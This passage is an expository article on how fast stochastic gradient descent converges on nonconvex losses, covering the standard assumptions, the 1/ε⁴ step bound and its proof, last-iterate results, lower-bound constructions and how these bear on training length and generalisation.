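# How fast stochastic gradient descent converges on nonconvex losses, and what that implies for training time and generalisation

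## What does SGD do, and what do convergence and generalisation mean?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the method used to train almost all neural networks. A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, or weights, and a loss function measures how badly its prediction fits a given example. SGD lowers the loss by adjusting the weights in many small steps, each computed from one randomly chosen example or a small batch of them. Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro proposed the method in 1951. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016) describes it as the core strategy for learning from very large datasets, where using every example for each step would take too much computation.

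The mathematical theory of SGD has two branches. Convergence theory bounds the number of steps after which progress on the training data has nearly stopped. Generalisation theory bounds how much worse the network does on new data than on its training data. Both are hard for neural networks because the loss is nonconvex, which roughly means its graph can have more than one valley.

If an engineer trains a network for twice as many steps, its loss on the training data normally keeps falling, but its loss on new data can rise or fall. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a language model with 150 million parameters for 100 passes over the same 75 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The loss on text outside the training set reached its lowest value, 4.015, at pass 16 and rose after that.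 Doubling the training from 8 passes to 16 therefore lowered this loss, but doubling it again to 32 raised it.

The turning point depends on the set-up. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) found it after roughly 9 to 14 passes over collections of 10 to 100 million tokens, while the training loss continued to fall. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) found that a second pass was worth nearly as much as fresh text. On a fixed collection, however, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. In *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), no model reached the turning point within four passes, but with 128 passes the models trained mostly on ordinary next-token prediction overfitted. Chen and colleagues used the AdamW optimiser, and Chai and Xiong mainly used Muon.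 Both derive from SGD and rescale the gradient before each step, so these results illustrate the question but do not directly test theorems about plain SGD.

### The update

One step of SGD is

w_{t+1} = w_t − η_t ∇f(w_t; z_i).

Here w_t is the vector of all parameters after t steps, z_i is the training example the algorithm picks at that step, and f(w; z) is the loss of the network with parameters w on example z. The gradient ∇f is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss increases fastest, so subtracting it moves the parameters in a direction that lowers the loss on that example. The step size η_t, also called the learning rate, multiplies the gradient. A step-size schedule sets how η_t changes over training. It may stay constant or shrink, for instance in proportion to 1/t.

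A training run takes T steps on n training examples, with batch size B. When B is larger than 1, each step uses the average of B gradients instead of a single gradient. An epoch, or pass, goes through the whole training set once and takes n/B steps, so T steps amount to TB/n epochs. With 50,000 examples and batches of 100, an epoch is 500 steps, and a run of 10,000 steps is 20 epochs.

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train faster, generalize better*, describe two common ways of picking examples. The algorithm can draw one uniformly at random at every step, so some examples turn up twice in an epoch and others not at all, or it can shuffle the training set and cycle through it. The exact gradient over all n examples would give a more accurate direction, but in the run above it would take as much computation as 500 SGD steps.

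### Training loss, population loss and the gap between them

The training loss is the average loss on the n training examples, which together form the sample S:

F_S(w) = (1/n) Σ_i f(w; z_i).

The population loss F(w) is the expected loss on a fresh example from the same distribution. Nobody can compute it without the whole distribution, but the average loss on a held-out test set estimates it. The estimate is good because the test examples did not influence the parameters. For a loss between 0 and 1, such as misclassification error, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the average over n test examples is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the expected value with probability at least 1 − δ. With 10,000 test examples and 95 per cent confidence, this margin is about 1.4 percentage points.

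The training examples allow no such argument, because SGD chose the parameters to suit them. Bottou and colleagues give the extreme case: a program that stores every training example with its label and guesses on everything else. It makes no training errors and has learned nothing about new inputs. The generalisation gap measures this failing, and it is the population loss minus the training loss. (Hardt and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which changes only the sign.) Adding and subtracting the training loss then gives

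F(w_T) = F_S(w_T) + [F(w_T) − F_S(w_T)].

This identity separates two questions that need different mathematics. Making the first term small is an optimisation problem, because F_S is a fixed function that the algorithm can query. The size of the bracketed term depends on how strongly the final parameters reflect quirks of the particular training sample. Hardt and colleagues bound this term using uniform stability, which limits how much the loss can change when one training example is replaced.

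A growing gap does no harm as long as the training loss falls by more than the gap grows. Suppose that doubling the number of steps lowers the training loss from 1.0 to 0.6 and widens the gap from 0.1 to 0.3. The population loss then falls from 1.1 to 0.9. If the next doubling lowers the training loss only to 0.5 and widens the gap to 0.6, the population loss goes back up to 1.1. These invented figures follow the same U-shaped curve as the language-model experiments. This is why practitioners stop early, when the loss on held-out data is lowest.

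Hardt and colleagues split the training loss of w_T into the lowest training loss any parameters could reach and the optimisation error, which is the amount by which w_T's training loss exceeds that minimum. On average over samples, the lowest training loss is no higher than the lowest population loss, because the minimising parameters can be chosen separately for each sample. The expected population loss of w_T therefore exceeds the lowest population loss by at most the expected optimisation error plus the expected gap between its population and training losses.

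All of this concerns the loss, and accuracy can behave differently. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model trained for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens. After its validation loss began to rise, the model kept getting better at telling right from wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, as the difference in loss between them continued to widen.

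### Convex and nonconvex losses

A function is convex if its graph never dips below any of its tangent lines. In one dimension, this means f(u) ≥ f(v) + f′(v)(u − v) for all u and v. The parabola f(w) = w² satisfies this inequality, since the difference between the two sides is (u − v)². If the slope at v is zero, the inequality becomes f(u) ≥ f(v) for every u, so any point where a convex function has zero slope is a global minimum. Some useful models have convex losses, such as a text classifier described by Bottou and colleagues that scores a document by a weighted sum over its words.

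The function f(w) = w⁴/4 − w³/3 − w² has slope w(w + 1)(w − 2), which is zero at three points. The global minimum is at w = 2, where f is about −2.67. There is also a local minimum at w = −1, where f is about −0.42, and a local maximum between them at w = 0. Gradient descent with small steps converges to 2 if it starts at 0.5, and to −1 if it starts at −0.5. The slope at −1 gives no indication that a lower point exists.

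Multiplying weights across layers is enough to make a network's loss nonconvex. Suppose a network has two weights, and multiplies its input by a and the result by b. If it should return the input 1 unchanged, its squared loss is (ab − 1)². A convex function is never higher at the midpoint of two points than at both of them, but this loss is 0 at a = b = 1 and at a = b = −1, and 1 at their midpoint, a = b = 0.

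### Why theorists settle for a small gradient

No algorithm, including SGD, is guaranteed to find the global minimum of nonconvex functions in general with a reasonable amount of computation. *Recent Theoretical Advances in Non-Convex Optimization* (Danilova, Dvurechensky and colleagues, 2020) gives two classical reasons.

The first is a counting argument. Suppose a function on the unit cube equals zero everywhere except inside one small cell, where it dips to −0.01. If the dip has slope 2, the cell can have sides of length 0.01, so there are 100 possible positions along each axis. A function of ten variables then has 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ cells that could contain the dip. An algorithm that queries values and gradients gets only zeros until it queries a point in the right cell. The number of queries needed to find the dip therefore grows exponentially with the number of parameters, and a network with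 ten parameters is very small.

Finding a function's global minimum can be hard even when its formula is known. Danilova and colleagues turn any list of integers into a polynomial of degree four whose minimum is zero exactly when the integers can be given plus and minus signs that make them add up to zero. Deciding whether such signs exist is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for thousands of problems for which nobody has found one. Finding a local minimum, or even recognising one, is also NP-hard for polynomials of low degree, as Ahmadi and Hall (2026) recall in *On Approximate Computation of Critical Points*.

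Theorists therefore settle for finding a point where the gradient is small. A stationary point has zero gradient, and an ε-stationary point has a gradient of length at most ε. Because SGD is random, Khaled and Richtárik (2020), in *Better Theory for SGD in the Nonconvex World*, require the expected squared length of the gradient to be at most ε². Convergence rates for SGD give the number of steps needed to reach such a point. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) explains that gradient information alone may offer no further progress at a stationary point, which need not be the global minimum.

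Minima, local maxima and saddles all meet the definition. A minimum can be global or, like w = −1 above, only local. The hilltop at w = 0 is a local maximum, and gradient descent moves away from it unless it starts exactly there. The two-weight network has a saddle at a = b = 0, where both slopes are zero and the loss is 1. The loss falls if a and b move away from zero with the same sign and rises if they do so with opposite signs. Outside pathological cases, a descent method that converges to a stationary point converges to a local minimum rather than a saddle, according to *Convex Until Proven Guilty* (2017).

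Plateaus are worse, because the gradient can be tiny while the loss is still near its highest value. For example, a model might pass a single weight w through the sigmoid function s(w) = 1/(1 + e^{−w}), which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If the target is 1, the loss is (1 − s(w))². At w = −10 the loss is 0.9999, almost the highest possible, and the slope is about −0.00009. That point is ε-stationary for ε = 0.0001, although the loss falls towards zero as w grows and has no exact stationary point. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (2017) cites a harder case, the Chebyshev-Rosenbrock function. It has only one stationary point, but at some points where the gradient is at most ε, its value exceeds the minimum by far more than ε.

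How strict a given ε is also depends on the scale of the loss. Ahmadi and Hall point out that multiplying a function by a constant multiplies its gradients by the same constant, so a tolerance of 0.01 may be strict for one loss and lax for another. And since a small gradient does not imply a small loss, a convergence theorem of this kind does not bound the optimisation error in the split above without further assumptions about the shape of the loss.

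### The standing assumptions

Even a point with a small gradient can be hard to find. Ahmadi and Hall prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find, for every cubic polynomial with a simple stationary point, a point where the gradient is appreciably smaller than the bound that holds trivially at the origin. Cubics are unbounded below, and their gradients change at a rate that grows without limit. The convergence rates for SGD assume a loss with neither property, and they also assume limited noise in the gradient. The stability bounds require the gradient itself to be bounded.

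**Smoothness.** A loss is smooth with constant β if moving a distance r changes the gradient by at most βr:

‖∇F(u) − ∇F(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖.

Smoothness rules out kinks, where the slope jumps. The parabola w² is smooth with β = 2, but |w| is not smooth because its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. The popular activation function max{0, x} also has a kink at zero, so strictly speaking, many real networks break the assumption. Smoothness also rules out curvature that grows without limit. The quartic above is smooth with β = 19 between −2 and 3, but no finite β works on the whole line. Where smoothness holds, the gradient cannot reverse until the parameters have moved a distance of at least ‖∇F‖/β. A full-gradient step with step size η moves them η‖∇F‖, which stays within that distance if η is at most 1/β. This is why the theorems tie the step size to β.

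**Bounded loss.** The loss must have a lower bound. The initial gap Δ is the loss at the start minus the lowest possible loss. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, are never negative, so this assumption is not restrictive in practice.

**Lipschitz loss.** The gradient on any single example has length at most G, so moving the parameters by a distance r changes the loss on any example by at most Gr. This condition differs from smoothness, since |w| satisfies it with G = 1 but is not smooth, and w² is smooth but violates it far from zero. Each SGD step is at most η_t G long, so T steps move the parameters at most G times the sum of the step sizes. Networks do not automatically satisfy this condition, but Hardt and colleagues observe that the common practice of gradient clipping, which shortens gradients that are too long, enforces a bound of this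 kind. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) clip at length 1 in *Pre-training under infinite compute*.

**Unbiased gradients with bounded noise.** The stochastic gradient g must equal the true gradient on average, and its variance around the true gradient must not exceed σ²:

E[g] = ∇F_S(w) and E‖g − ∇F_S(w)‖² ≤ σ².

The first assumption is that the stochastic gradient is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the gradient of the training loss. Picking examples uniformly at random guarantees this, because the average of the single-example gradients is the gradient of the training loss. The second assumption is that the variance of the stochastic gradient stays bounded as the parameters move. Averaging over B independent examples divides this variance by B.

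The assumption that gradient noise has bounded variance fails in very simple cases. Suppose a training set has two examples with losses w² and 0. Their gradients are 2w and 0, so the true gradient is w and the variance is w², which exceeds any constant σ² when |w| is large enough. If each example's loss is Lipschitz with constant G, the variance is at most G². Khaled and Richtárik criticise the bounded-variance assumption for this reason, and prove convergence under a weaker condition that lets the noise grow with the loss.

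## How many steps does SGD need to make the gradient small?

On a smooth loss, SGD with a well-chosen constant step size reaches an ε-stationary point within about 8Δβσ²/ε⁴ steps, where Δ is the gap between the initial loss and its minimum, β the smoothness constant and σ² the variance of the gradient noise. *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming* (Ghadimi and Lan, 2013) gave the first bound of this kind. Earlier guarantees for a finite number of SGD steps assumed convexity.

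Their theorem assumes that the training loss F_S is smooth and has a lower bound, and that the stochastic gradients are unbiased with variance at most σ². If SGD takes T steps of constant size η ≤ 1/β, then

(1/T) Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} E‖∇F_S(w_t)‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + βησ².

The left-hand side is the squared length of the gradient, averaged over the run and over the random choice of examples. Ghadimi and Lan prove a more general version in which the step size may vary. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) also gives the constant-step form, with its proof.

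### The proof

Smoothness limits how far the loss can rise above its tangent. On the straight line from w to v, the gradient at distance r from w differs from ∇F_S(w) by at most βr. Adding up these differences along the line gives at most β‖v − w‖²/2, so

F_S(v) ≤ F_S(w) + ⟨∇F_S(w), v − w⟩ + (β/2)‖v − w‖².

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the results. SGD moves from w_t to w_{t+1} = w_t − ηg_t, where g_t is the stochastic gradient. Putting these two points into the inequality gives

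F_S(w_{t+1}) ≤ F_S(w_t) − η⟨∇F_S(w_t), g_t⟩ + (βη²/2)‖g_t‖².

The next step is to average over the random example while holding w_t fixed. Since g_t equals the true gradient on average, the inner product becomes ‖∇F_S(w_t)‖². The mean squared length of a random vector is the squared length of its mean plus its variance, so E‖g_t‖² is at most ‖∇F_S(w_t)‖² + σ². Therefore

E[F_S(w_{t+1})] ≤ F_S(w_t) − η(1 − βη/2)‖∇F_S(w_t)‖² + βη²σ²/2.

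Because η ≤ 1/β, the factor in brackets is at least 1/2. One step therefore lowers the expected loss by at least (η/2)‖∇F_S(w_t)‖² − βη²σ²/2, where the second term comes from the gradient noise. Once the squared gradient norm has fallen to βησ², the two terms are equal and the inequality no longer guarantees progress.

Finally, average over the whole run and add up the inequalities for all T steps. Every intermediate loss appears once on each side and cancels, which leaves

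(η/2) Σ E‖∇F_S(w_t)‖² ≤ F_S(w_0) − E[F_S(w_T)] + Tβη²σ²/2.

The loss cannot fall by more than Δ, so we can replace the difference of losses on the right with Δ. Multiplying both sides by 2/(ηT) gives the theorem. The argument does not require the loss to be convex.

### Choosing the step size

The term 2Δ/(ηT) arises because the loss can fall by at most Δ in total. A large gradient makes the loss fall quickly, so a long run cannot have large gradients throughout. The term shrinks as the number of steps T or the step size η increases.

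The noise term βησ² does not depend on T. A single example's gradient is usually nonzero even where the true gradient is zero, so SGD keeps moving and overshoots. SGD does reach such a noise floor on the parabola F_S(w) = βw²/2 with noise of variance σ². The iterates end up fluctuating randomly around the minimum, with an expected squared gradient of βησ²/(2 − βη), which is at least half of the noise term. *Provable Complexity Improvement of AdaGrad over SGD* (2024) gives a one-dimensional example in which SGD with a constant step size alternates between two points, and the gradient has length ε at both.

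Larger steps shrink the travel term and raise the noise term, and their sum is smallest when the two are equal. This happens at η = √(2Δ/(βσ²T)), where the bound becomes

√(8Δβσ²/T).

The squared gradient therefore falls in proportion to 1/√T. Setting the bound equal to ε² gives T = 8Δβσ²/ε⁴, with a step size of ε²/(2βσ²). Some papers, including Ghadimi and Lan's, use ε for the squared length of the gradient, so the same result appears as 1/ε².

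With Δ = β = σ = 1, reaching ε = 0.1 takes 80,000 steps of size 0.005. Halving the target to ε = 0.05 takes 1.28 million steps, 16 times as many, and the step size must be a quarter as large. Keeping the step size at 0.005 for 1.28 million steps would lower the travel term to about 0.0003 but leave the noise term at 0.005, which guarantees only ε ≈ 0.073.

Gradient descent uses the exact gradient, so its steps can have the full size 1/β and the bound is 2Δβ/T. It therefore needs only 2Δβ/ε² steps, or 200 for ε = 0.1, but each step needs the gradients of all n examples. *Natasha 2* (Allen-Zhu, 2017) compares the two methods by the number of single-example gradients they need, which is of order 1/ε⁴ for SGD and n/ε² for gradient descent. For a training set of 50,000 examples and the constants above, the counts are as follows.

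| Target ε | SGD steps, one gradient each | Gradient descent steps | Gradients for gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80,000 | 200 | 10 million |
| 0.05 | 1.28 million | 800 | 40 million |
| 0.01 | 800 million | 20,000 | 1 billion |
| 0.005 | 12.8 billion | 80,000 | 4 billion |

By these bounds, SGD is cheaper as long as n exceeds 4σ²/ε², which is 400 examples for ε = 0.1 but 160,000 for ε = 0.005. SGD owes its advantage to large datasets and modest accuracy. (Larger batches lie between the two methods, because averaging reduces σ².)

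The best step size depends on Δ, β and σ, which nobody knows exactly for a real network. Doubling or halving the best step size raises the bound on the squared gradient by only 25 per cent. An error by a factor of ten raises it about fivefold, and compensating for that takes roughly 25 times as many steps. Ghadimi and Lan show that the 1/√T rate still holds if the user overestimates β by a factor of up to √T.

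### The best point, a random point and the last point

The theorem bounds the expected squared gradient norm averaged over the run. At least one iterate must do no worse than this average, but finding it would require computing the full gradient at every step, which SGD is designed to avoid. Ghadimi and Lan instead return an iterate chosen at random. With a constant step size, this is equivalent to stopping the run at a uniformly random step, and the expected squared gradient norm there equals the average.

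A bound on the expectation still allows some bad runs. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the squared gradient at the random point exceeds 20 times the bound is at most 5 per cent. To guarantee ε = 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence this way, the bound must be 20 times smaller, which takes 400 times as many steps, or 32 million instead of 80,000. Ghadimi and Lan reduce the number of steps needed by making several independent runs, estimating the gradient at each output from additional examples, and keeping the output with the smallest estimate. With six runs, the chance that the squared gradient exceeds twice the bound in all of them is at most 1 in 64.

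In practice, engineers run SGD for a fixed number of steps and keep the last point. *Demystifying the Myths and Legends of Non-Convex Convergence of SGD* (Dutta, Bergou and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of ResNet-50, an image classifier whose training takes roughly 600,000 steps. The classical theorem implies only that the gradient is small at one or more of those steps, not necessarily the last.

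Drori and Shamir (2021), in *The Complexity of Finding Stationary Points with Stochastic Gradient Descent*, use a simple example to prove that no theorem of the same kind can guarantee a small gradient at the last point. Take a loss of one variable that is flat at −1/2 to the left of w = −1, flat at 1/2 to the right of w = 1, and rises smoothly in between, with slope 1 at w = 0. A run that starts on either flat part never moves, because the gradient there is zero. The end point of gradient descent after a fixed number of steps depends continuously on the starting point, so some starting point leads to an end point of exactly 0, where the slope is steepest. That run spends most of its steps moving slowly away from the upper plateau, where the slope is tiny, and is on the steep part when its steps run out. Its gradient is therefore small on average, as the theorem requires, but large at the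 last point.

Increasing T does not help, because a different starting point has the same effect for the larger T. Drori and Shamir extend the example to noisy gradients by placing the slope along one of very many coordinates, where the noise is negligible. Their result covers any output that is a fixed continuous function of the iterates, such as their average. The starting point in this worst case is tailored to T and the step sizes, so the result does not imply that the last point of an ordinary run has a large gradient.

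Dutta and colleagues prove that, for any fixed fraction φ, the last φT steps of a T-step run contain an ε-stationary point if T is at least of order 1/(φ²ε⁴). The squared gradients in those steps cannot add up to more than those of the whole run, so their average is at most 1/φ times the overall average. For the last 5 per cent of the run, the bound on the squared gradient is 20 times larger than for the whole run, and guaranteeing the same ε takes 400 times as many steps.

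They also show that nearly all points in the last stretch are ε-stationary once T is large enough. The theorem above makes this plausible. After 8 million steps with the constants used here, the average squared gradient is at most 0.001, so at most a tenth of all steps can have an expected squared gradient above 0.01. Even if all of these steps fell in the last fifth of the run, they would make up at most half of it, and this limit shrinks as T grows. In an experiment on logistic regression with a nonconvex penalty and 1,605 examples, the share of ε-stationary points in the last fifth of the run rose towards 1. A second experiment, on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, gave similar results, but it used a much looser threshold of 1 and a loss with kinks, which the theorem does not cover.

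The proof fails if the last stretch is a constant number of steps rather than a constant fraction of the run, so it does not cover the last point. Khaled and Richtárik cite a result of Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (2000) that SGD converges with probability one under a condition close to bounded variance. This does not conflict with Drori and Shamir's example, because the result does not give a number of steps that is enough for all smooth losses.

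Convex losses are much easier in this respect. *Last-Iterate Complexity of SGD for Convex and Smooth Stochastic Problems* (Garrigos, Cortild and colleagues, 2025) proves that the excess loss at the last point after T steps falls in proportion to 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, without assuming bounded variance. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Methods for Unbounded Problems* (2026) extends such results to problems with constraints or penalties, and removes the logarithm when the user fixes T in advance.

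### The loss at the end of the run

The theorem also does little to constrain the final loss. The summed inequality in the proof implies that the expected final loss exceeds the initial loss by at most Tβη²σ²/2, which equals Δ with the balanced step size. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a run that ends with twice its initial excess loss and still has small gradients on average.

At the other extreme, SGD might start on a plateau like the one in the sigmoid example, where the starting point is already ε-stationary and the theorem's guarantee holds without any training. Bounding the loss itself requires additional structure, such as convexity or the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, under which a small gradient implies a small excess loss.

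### Noise that grows with the loss

The proof used a single constant σ² for the noise everywhere, which does not exist even for the training set with the two losses w² and 0. Khaled and Richtárik replace the assumption with a condition they call expected smoothness:

E‖g‖² ≤ 2A(F_S(w) − F*) + B‖∇F_S(w)‖² + C.

Here F* is the lowest possible training loss, and A, B and C are constants. Bounded variance is the special case A = 0, B = 1 and C = σ². The two-example training set satisfies the condition with A = 2 and B = C = 0.

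The excess-loss term makes the condition so general. Other conditions let the noise grow only with the gradient, so they fail for a loss that looks like |w| far from zero and has gradient noise of ±√|w|. Far from zero, the true gradient stays at length 1 while the noise grows without limit. The loss also grows, so expected smoothness holds with A = 1/2, B = 0 and C = 2.

If each example's loss is smooth and has a lower bound, expected smoothness follows. For a function f with smoothness constant β, a step of length ‖∇f‖/β against the gradient lowers f by at least ‖∇f‖²/(2β). Since f cannot fall below its minimum, ‖∇f‖² is at most 2β times the difference between f and its minimum. Averaging this inequality over the training examples gives the condition with A = β, B = 0 and C equal to 2β times the gap between the lowest training loss and the average of the lowest losses on the individual examples.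 This gap is zero if one setting of the parameters minimises the loss on every example.

Noise that grows with the loss can feed on itself: a step that raises the loss also raises the noise in the next step. In Khaled and Richtárik's bound, the travel term acquires the factor (1 + βη²A)^T, which grows exponentially in T if the step size stays the same. Their remedy is to keep η below 1/√(βAT), so that the factor never exceeds e ≈ 2.7. SGD then reaches an ε-stationary point within

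T = (12Δβ/ε²) · max{B, 12ΔA/ε², 2C/ε²}

steps. The exponent is 4 again, and with A = C = 0 and B = 1 the formula reduces to the 1/ε² rate of gradient descent.

Dropping the bounded-variance assumption need not weaken the guarantee much. With Δ = β = A = 1, no mismatch and ε = 0.1, Khaled and Richtárik's formula gives 1.44 million steps. The *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) gives a tighter bound, assuming only that every example's loss is smooth. That bound is 80,000 steps in the same case, equal to Ghadimi and Lan's, and 180,000 if the mismatch is 1.

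Khaled and Richtárik also tested expected smoothness on logistic regression with a nonconvex penalty, using 32,561 examples and 500 steps of SGD. It fitted the measured gradients with a mean squared error of 0.41, compared with 0.57 for a condition that uses only the gradient and a constant. The problem has 123 parameters, so the fit is weak evidence about deep networks.

More extreme noise does slow convergence. *Beyond Bounded Variance* (Upadhyay, Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) lets the variance grow with the squared distance from the starting point. The best possible number of steps then grows as 1/ε⁶, and a variant of SGD with momentum and normalised steps achieves this rate. If single gradients are occasionally so large that their variance is infinite, the exponent depends on how heavy the tail of the noise is. In *LongTails* (2026), Tyurin, Pham and colleagues used AI agents and the proof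 checker Lean to prove that the optimiser Adam needs on the order of 1/εᵖ steps when only the α-th moment of the noise is finite, where p = 2 + α/(α − 1). This exponent is 4 for α = 2 (finite variance) and 5 for α = 1.5.

### SGD cannot beat 1/ε⁴ in general

Drori and Shamir show that a better proof could not lower the exponent of 4 in the bound of 8Δβσ²/ε⁴ steps. They construct a smooth loss on which SGD makes as little progress as the theorem allows.

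The loss has one parameter for every step of the run. Along the first coordinate, it slopes downwards with a constant gradient of length G. At each step, the noise moves SGD by ±ησ along a new coordinate, where the loss has a small bump. SGD always lands on a flat part of the bump, at height βη²σ²/16, so the bump raises the loss without contributing to the gradient. Each step therefore lowers the loss by ηG² along the slope and raises it by βη²σ²/16 on the bump, for a net decrease of at most 4G⁴/(βσ²) at any step size.

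The gradient has length G everywhere on the slope, and SGD needs at least Δβσ²/(4G⁴) steps to reach the end because the loss must first fall by about Δ. With G = ε, SGD therefore needs about Δβσ²/(4ε⁴) steps to get the gradient below ε. Every iterate on the slope has the same gradient, so choosing the best or a random one does not help, and neither do step sizes that adapt to the lengths of past gradients.

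For Δ = β = σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, this lower bound is about 2,500 steps. The upper bound of 80,000 is somewhat loose because the proof replaced 1 − βη/2 with 1/2, although the original factor is close to 1 when the step size η is small. Without that simplification, the upper bound is about 20,000 steps, eight times the lower bound.

The bumps and tailored noise are artificial, but plain SGD can be just as slow without them. Drori and Shamir prove that even on convex quadratic functions with Gaussian noise, the smallest squared gradient over a run of T steps is at least of order 1/√T. The result holds for constant step sizes and for the usual schedules that shrink as a power of the step number t.

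The proof for quadratics bounds the travel term and the noise term separately from below. If the step sizes add up to a total of H, a very shallow bowl with curvature 1/H defeats SGD. Its squared gradient starts at 2Δ/H, and H is just too short to reduce it by more than a constant factor. On a steep bowl with curvature β, the iterates fluctuate around the minimum as on the parabola above, and the squared gradient cannot stay far below βησ². A step size that suits one bowl is too small or too large for the other. (Steps of size c/t fare especially badly on the shallow bowl, because their total grows only as the logarithm of T.)

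The result for quadratics applies to the points that SGD visits, not to combinations of them. On convex losses, more complicated algorithms find a point with a small gradient in roughly 1/ε² steps. On nonconvex losses, a lower bound of order 1/ε⁴ holds for every method that uses stochastic gradients under the same assumptions, so a faster rate requires stronger assumptions.

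## Can any method be faster, and under which assumptions?

*Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (Arjevani, Foster and colleagues, 2019) proves that for any algorithm that uses noisy gradients, there is a smooth loss on which it needs at least cΔβσ²/ε⁴ gradients, where c is a fixed constant. Ghadimi and Lan's bound for SGD has the same form, so SGD is optimal up to a constant factor.

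### A chain of hidden coordinates

The hard loss has m coordinates arranged in a chain:

F(w) = −Ψ(1)Φ(w₁) + Σ_{i=2}^{m} [Ψ(−w_{i−1})Φ(−w_i) − Ψ(w_{i−1})Φ(w_i)].

Φ is a smooth S-shaped curve, and Ψ is zero up to 1/2 and then rises. At the starting point w = 0, every term with i ≥ 2 contains the factor Ψ(0) = 0, so the loss slopes only along w₁. The slope along w₂ stays zero until w₁ is more than 1/2 away from zero, the slope along w₃ stays zero until w₂ is, and so on. The gradient's norm exceeds 1 while the last coordinate lies between −1 and 1. An algorithm that starts at zero must therefore move all m coordinates away from zero, in order, before the gradient becomes small.

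The function comes from the 2017 paper *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I*, which deals with exact gradients. Arjevani and colleagues rescale it so that its smoothness constant is β, the loss can fall by at most Δ, and the gradient norm stays above 2ε along the chain. The chain can then have about Δβ/(7,300ε²) coordinates.

They then add noise to the next undiscovered coordinate and to nothing else. With probability 1 − p, the stochastic gradient has a zero there. With probability p, it has the true slope multiplied by 1/p, so it is correct on average. The slope is at most 46ε, which keeps the variance below (46ε)²/p. Setting p to about 2,100ε²/σ² keeps it below σ². An algorithm now waits for 1/p gradients on average before each new coordinate appears, so the whole chain takes m/p gradients, which is of order Δβσ²/ε⁴. (If the noise wiped out the whole gradient at once, the variance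 would grow with the length of the chain and break the assumption.)

An algorithm might try to move along coordinates before any gradient has revealed them. To prevent this, the proof randomly rotates the chain in a space with many more dimensions, where a guess almost never points along the next link.

The constant c is tiny. For Δ = β = σ = 1 and ε = 0.001, the chain has 137 coordinates, each of which appears about once in 470 gradients, and the proof shows that an algorithm needs at least about 32,000 gradients. Ghadimi and Lan's upper bound is 8 trillion, so the theorem determines the exponent but not the number of steps. Drori and Shamir's lower bound, which applies only to SGD, is 250 billion, much closer to the upper bound.

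Arjevani and colleagues extend the result to gradients of actual loss functions f(w; z), and to algorithms that choose which example to query. The second extension, however, uses a training set that would have more than 10³⁶⁰ examples with the numbers above. On a training set of ordinary size, the 1/ε⁴ bound does not rule out faster methods.

### Why the costs multiply

Without noise, the best method needs of order Δβ/ε² gradients. Estimating a single gradient to within ε takes σ²/ε² examples. The lower bound is the product of these two numbers because, on the chain, an algorithm has to estimate the gradient again at every link, and the gradients at one link contain no information about the next.

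*The Complexity of Making the Gradient Small in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Foster, Sekhari and colleagues, 2019) shows that on convex losses the smallest possible number of gradients is the sum √(Δβ)/ε + σ²/ε², up to logarithmic factors. With Δ = β = σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is about 10,000 gradients, compared with 100 million in the nonconvex case, ignoring constants.

One method first finds a rough minimum of the loss, then adds a quadratic penalty centred on that point and minimises the sum. Each later round adds another penalty, twice as strong as the last and centred on the newest point, and minimises again. On a convex loss, each penalty increases the curvature, so each round starts near the minimum it is looking for. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the smoothness constant, so the method has to average out the gradient noise only a few times instead of Δβ/ε²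 times.

### What extra assumptions buy

The table gives the number of gradients needed under each of the main assumptions that theorists add to smoothness and bounded variance. It shows only the dependence on ε, without constants or logarithms. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how the loss curves in each direction.

| Extra assumption | Gradients | At ε = 0.01 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
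| None | 1/ε⁴ | 100 million | SGD |
| On a typical example, nearby points have similar gradients (mean-squared smoothness) | 1/ε³ | 1 million | Variance reduction |
| The Hessian changes gradually (Lipschitz Hessian) | 1/ε³·⁵ | 10 million | Momentum with extrapolation |
| Lipschitz Hessian, and the method can multiply the Hessian by a vector | 1/ε³ | 1 million | Variance reduction with Hessian-vector products |
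| Lipschitz Hessian and a smooth loss on every example | 1/ε⁴, and the point is not a clear saddle | 100 million | SGD with added random noise |
| PL condition | 1/ε², and the loss approaches its global minimum | 10,000 | SGD |

### Variance reduction

Plain SGD uses each gradient once and then throws it away. Momentum, a common modification, moves along a running average of past gradients instead:

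d_t = (1 − a)d_{t−1} + a∇f(w_t; z_t).

When a is small, the method averages roughly the last 1/a gradients, which reduces the variance to about aσ². But the old gradients were computed at points the algorithm has since left. If each step has length η‖d‖, this adds an error of up to βη‖d‖/a to the average.

This delay cancels the benefit of averaging. Suppose the gradient has length ε. To keep the noise in the average below ε, a must be about ε²/σ². To keep the delay error below ε as well, η must be about a/β = ε²/(βσ²), which is plain SGD's step size up to a constant. Each step lowers the loss by about ηε², so the run takes about Δ/(ηε²) = Δβσ²/ε⁴ steps, as before. *Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum* (2026) also notes that momentum reduces the variance without improving the rate.

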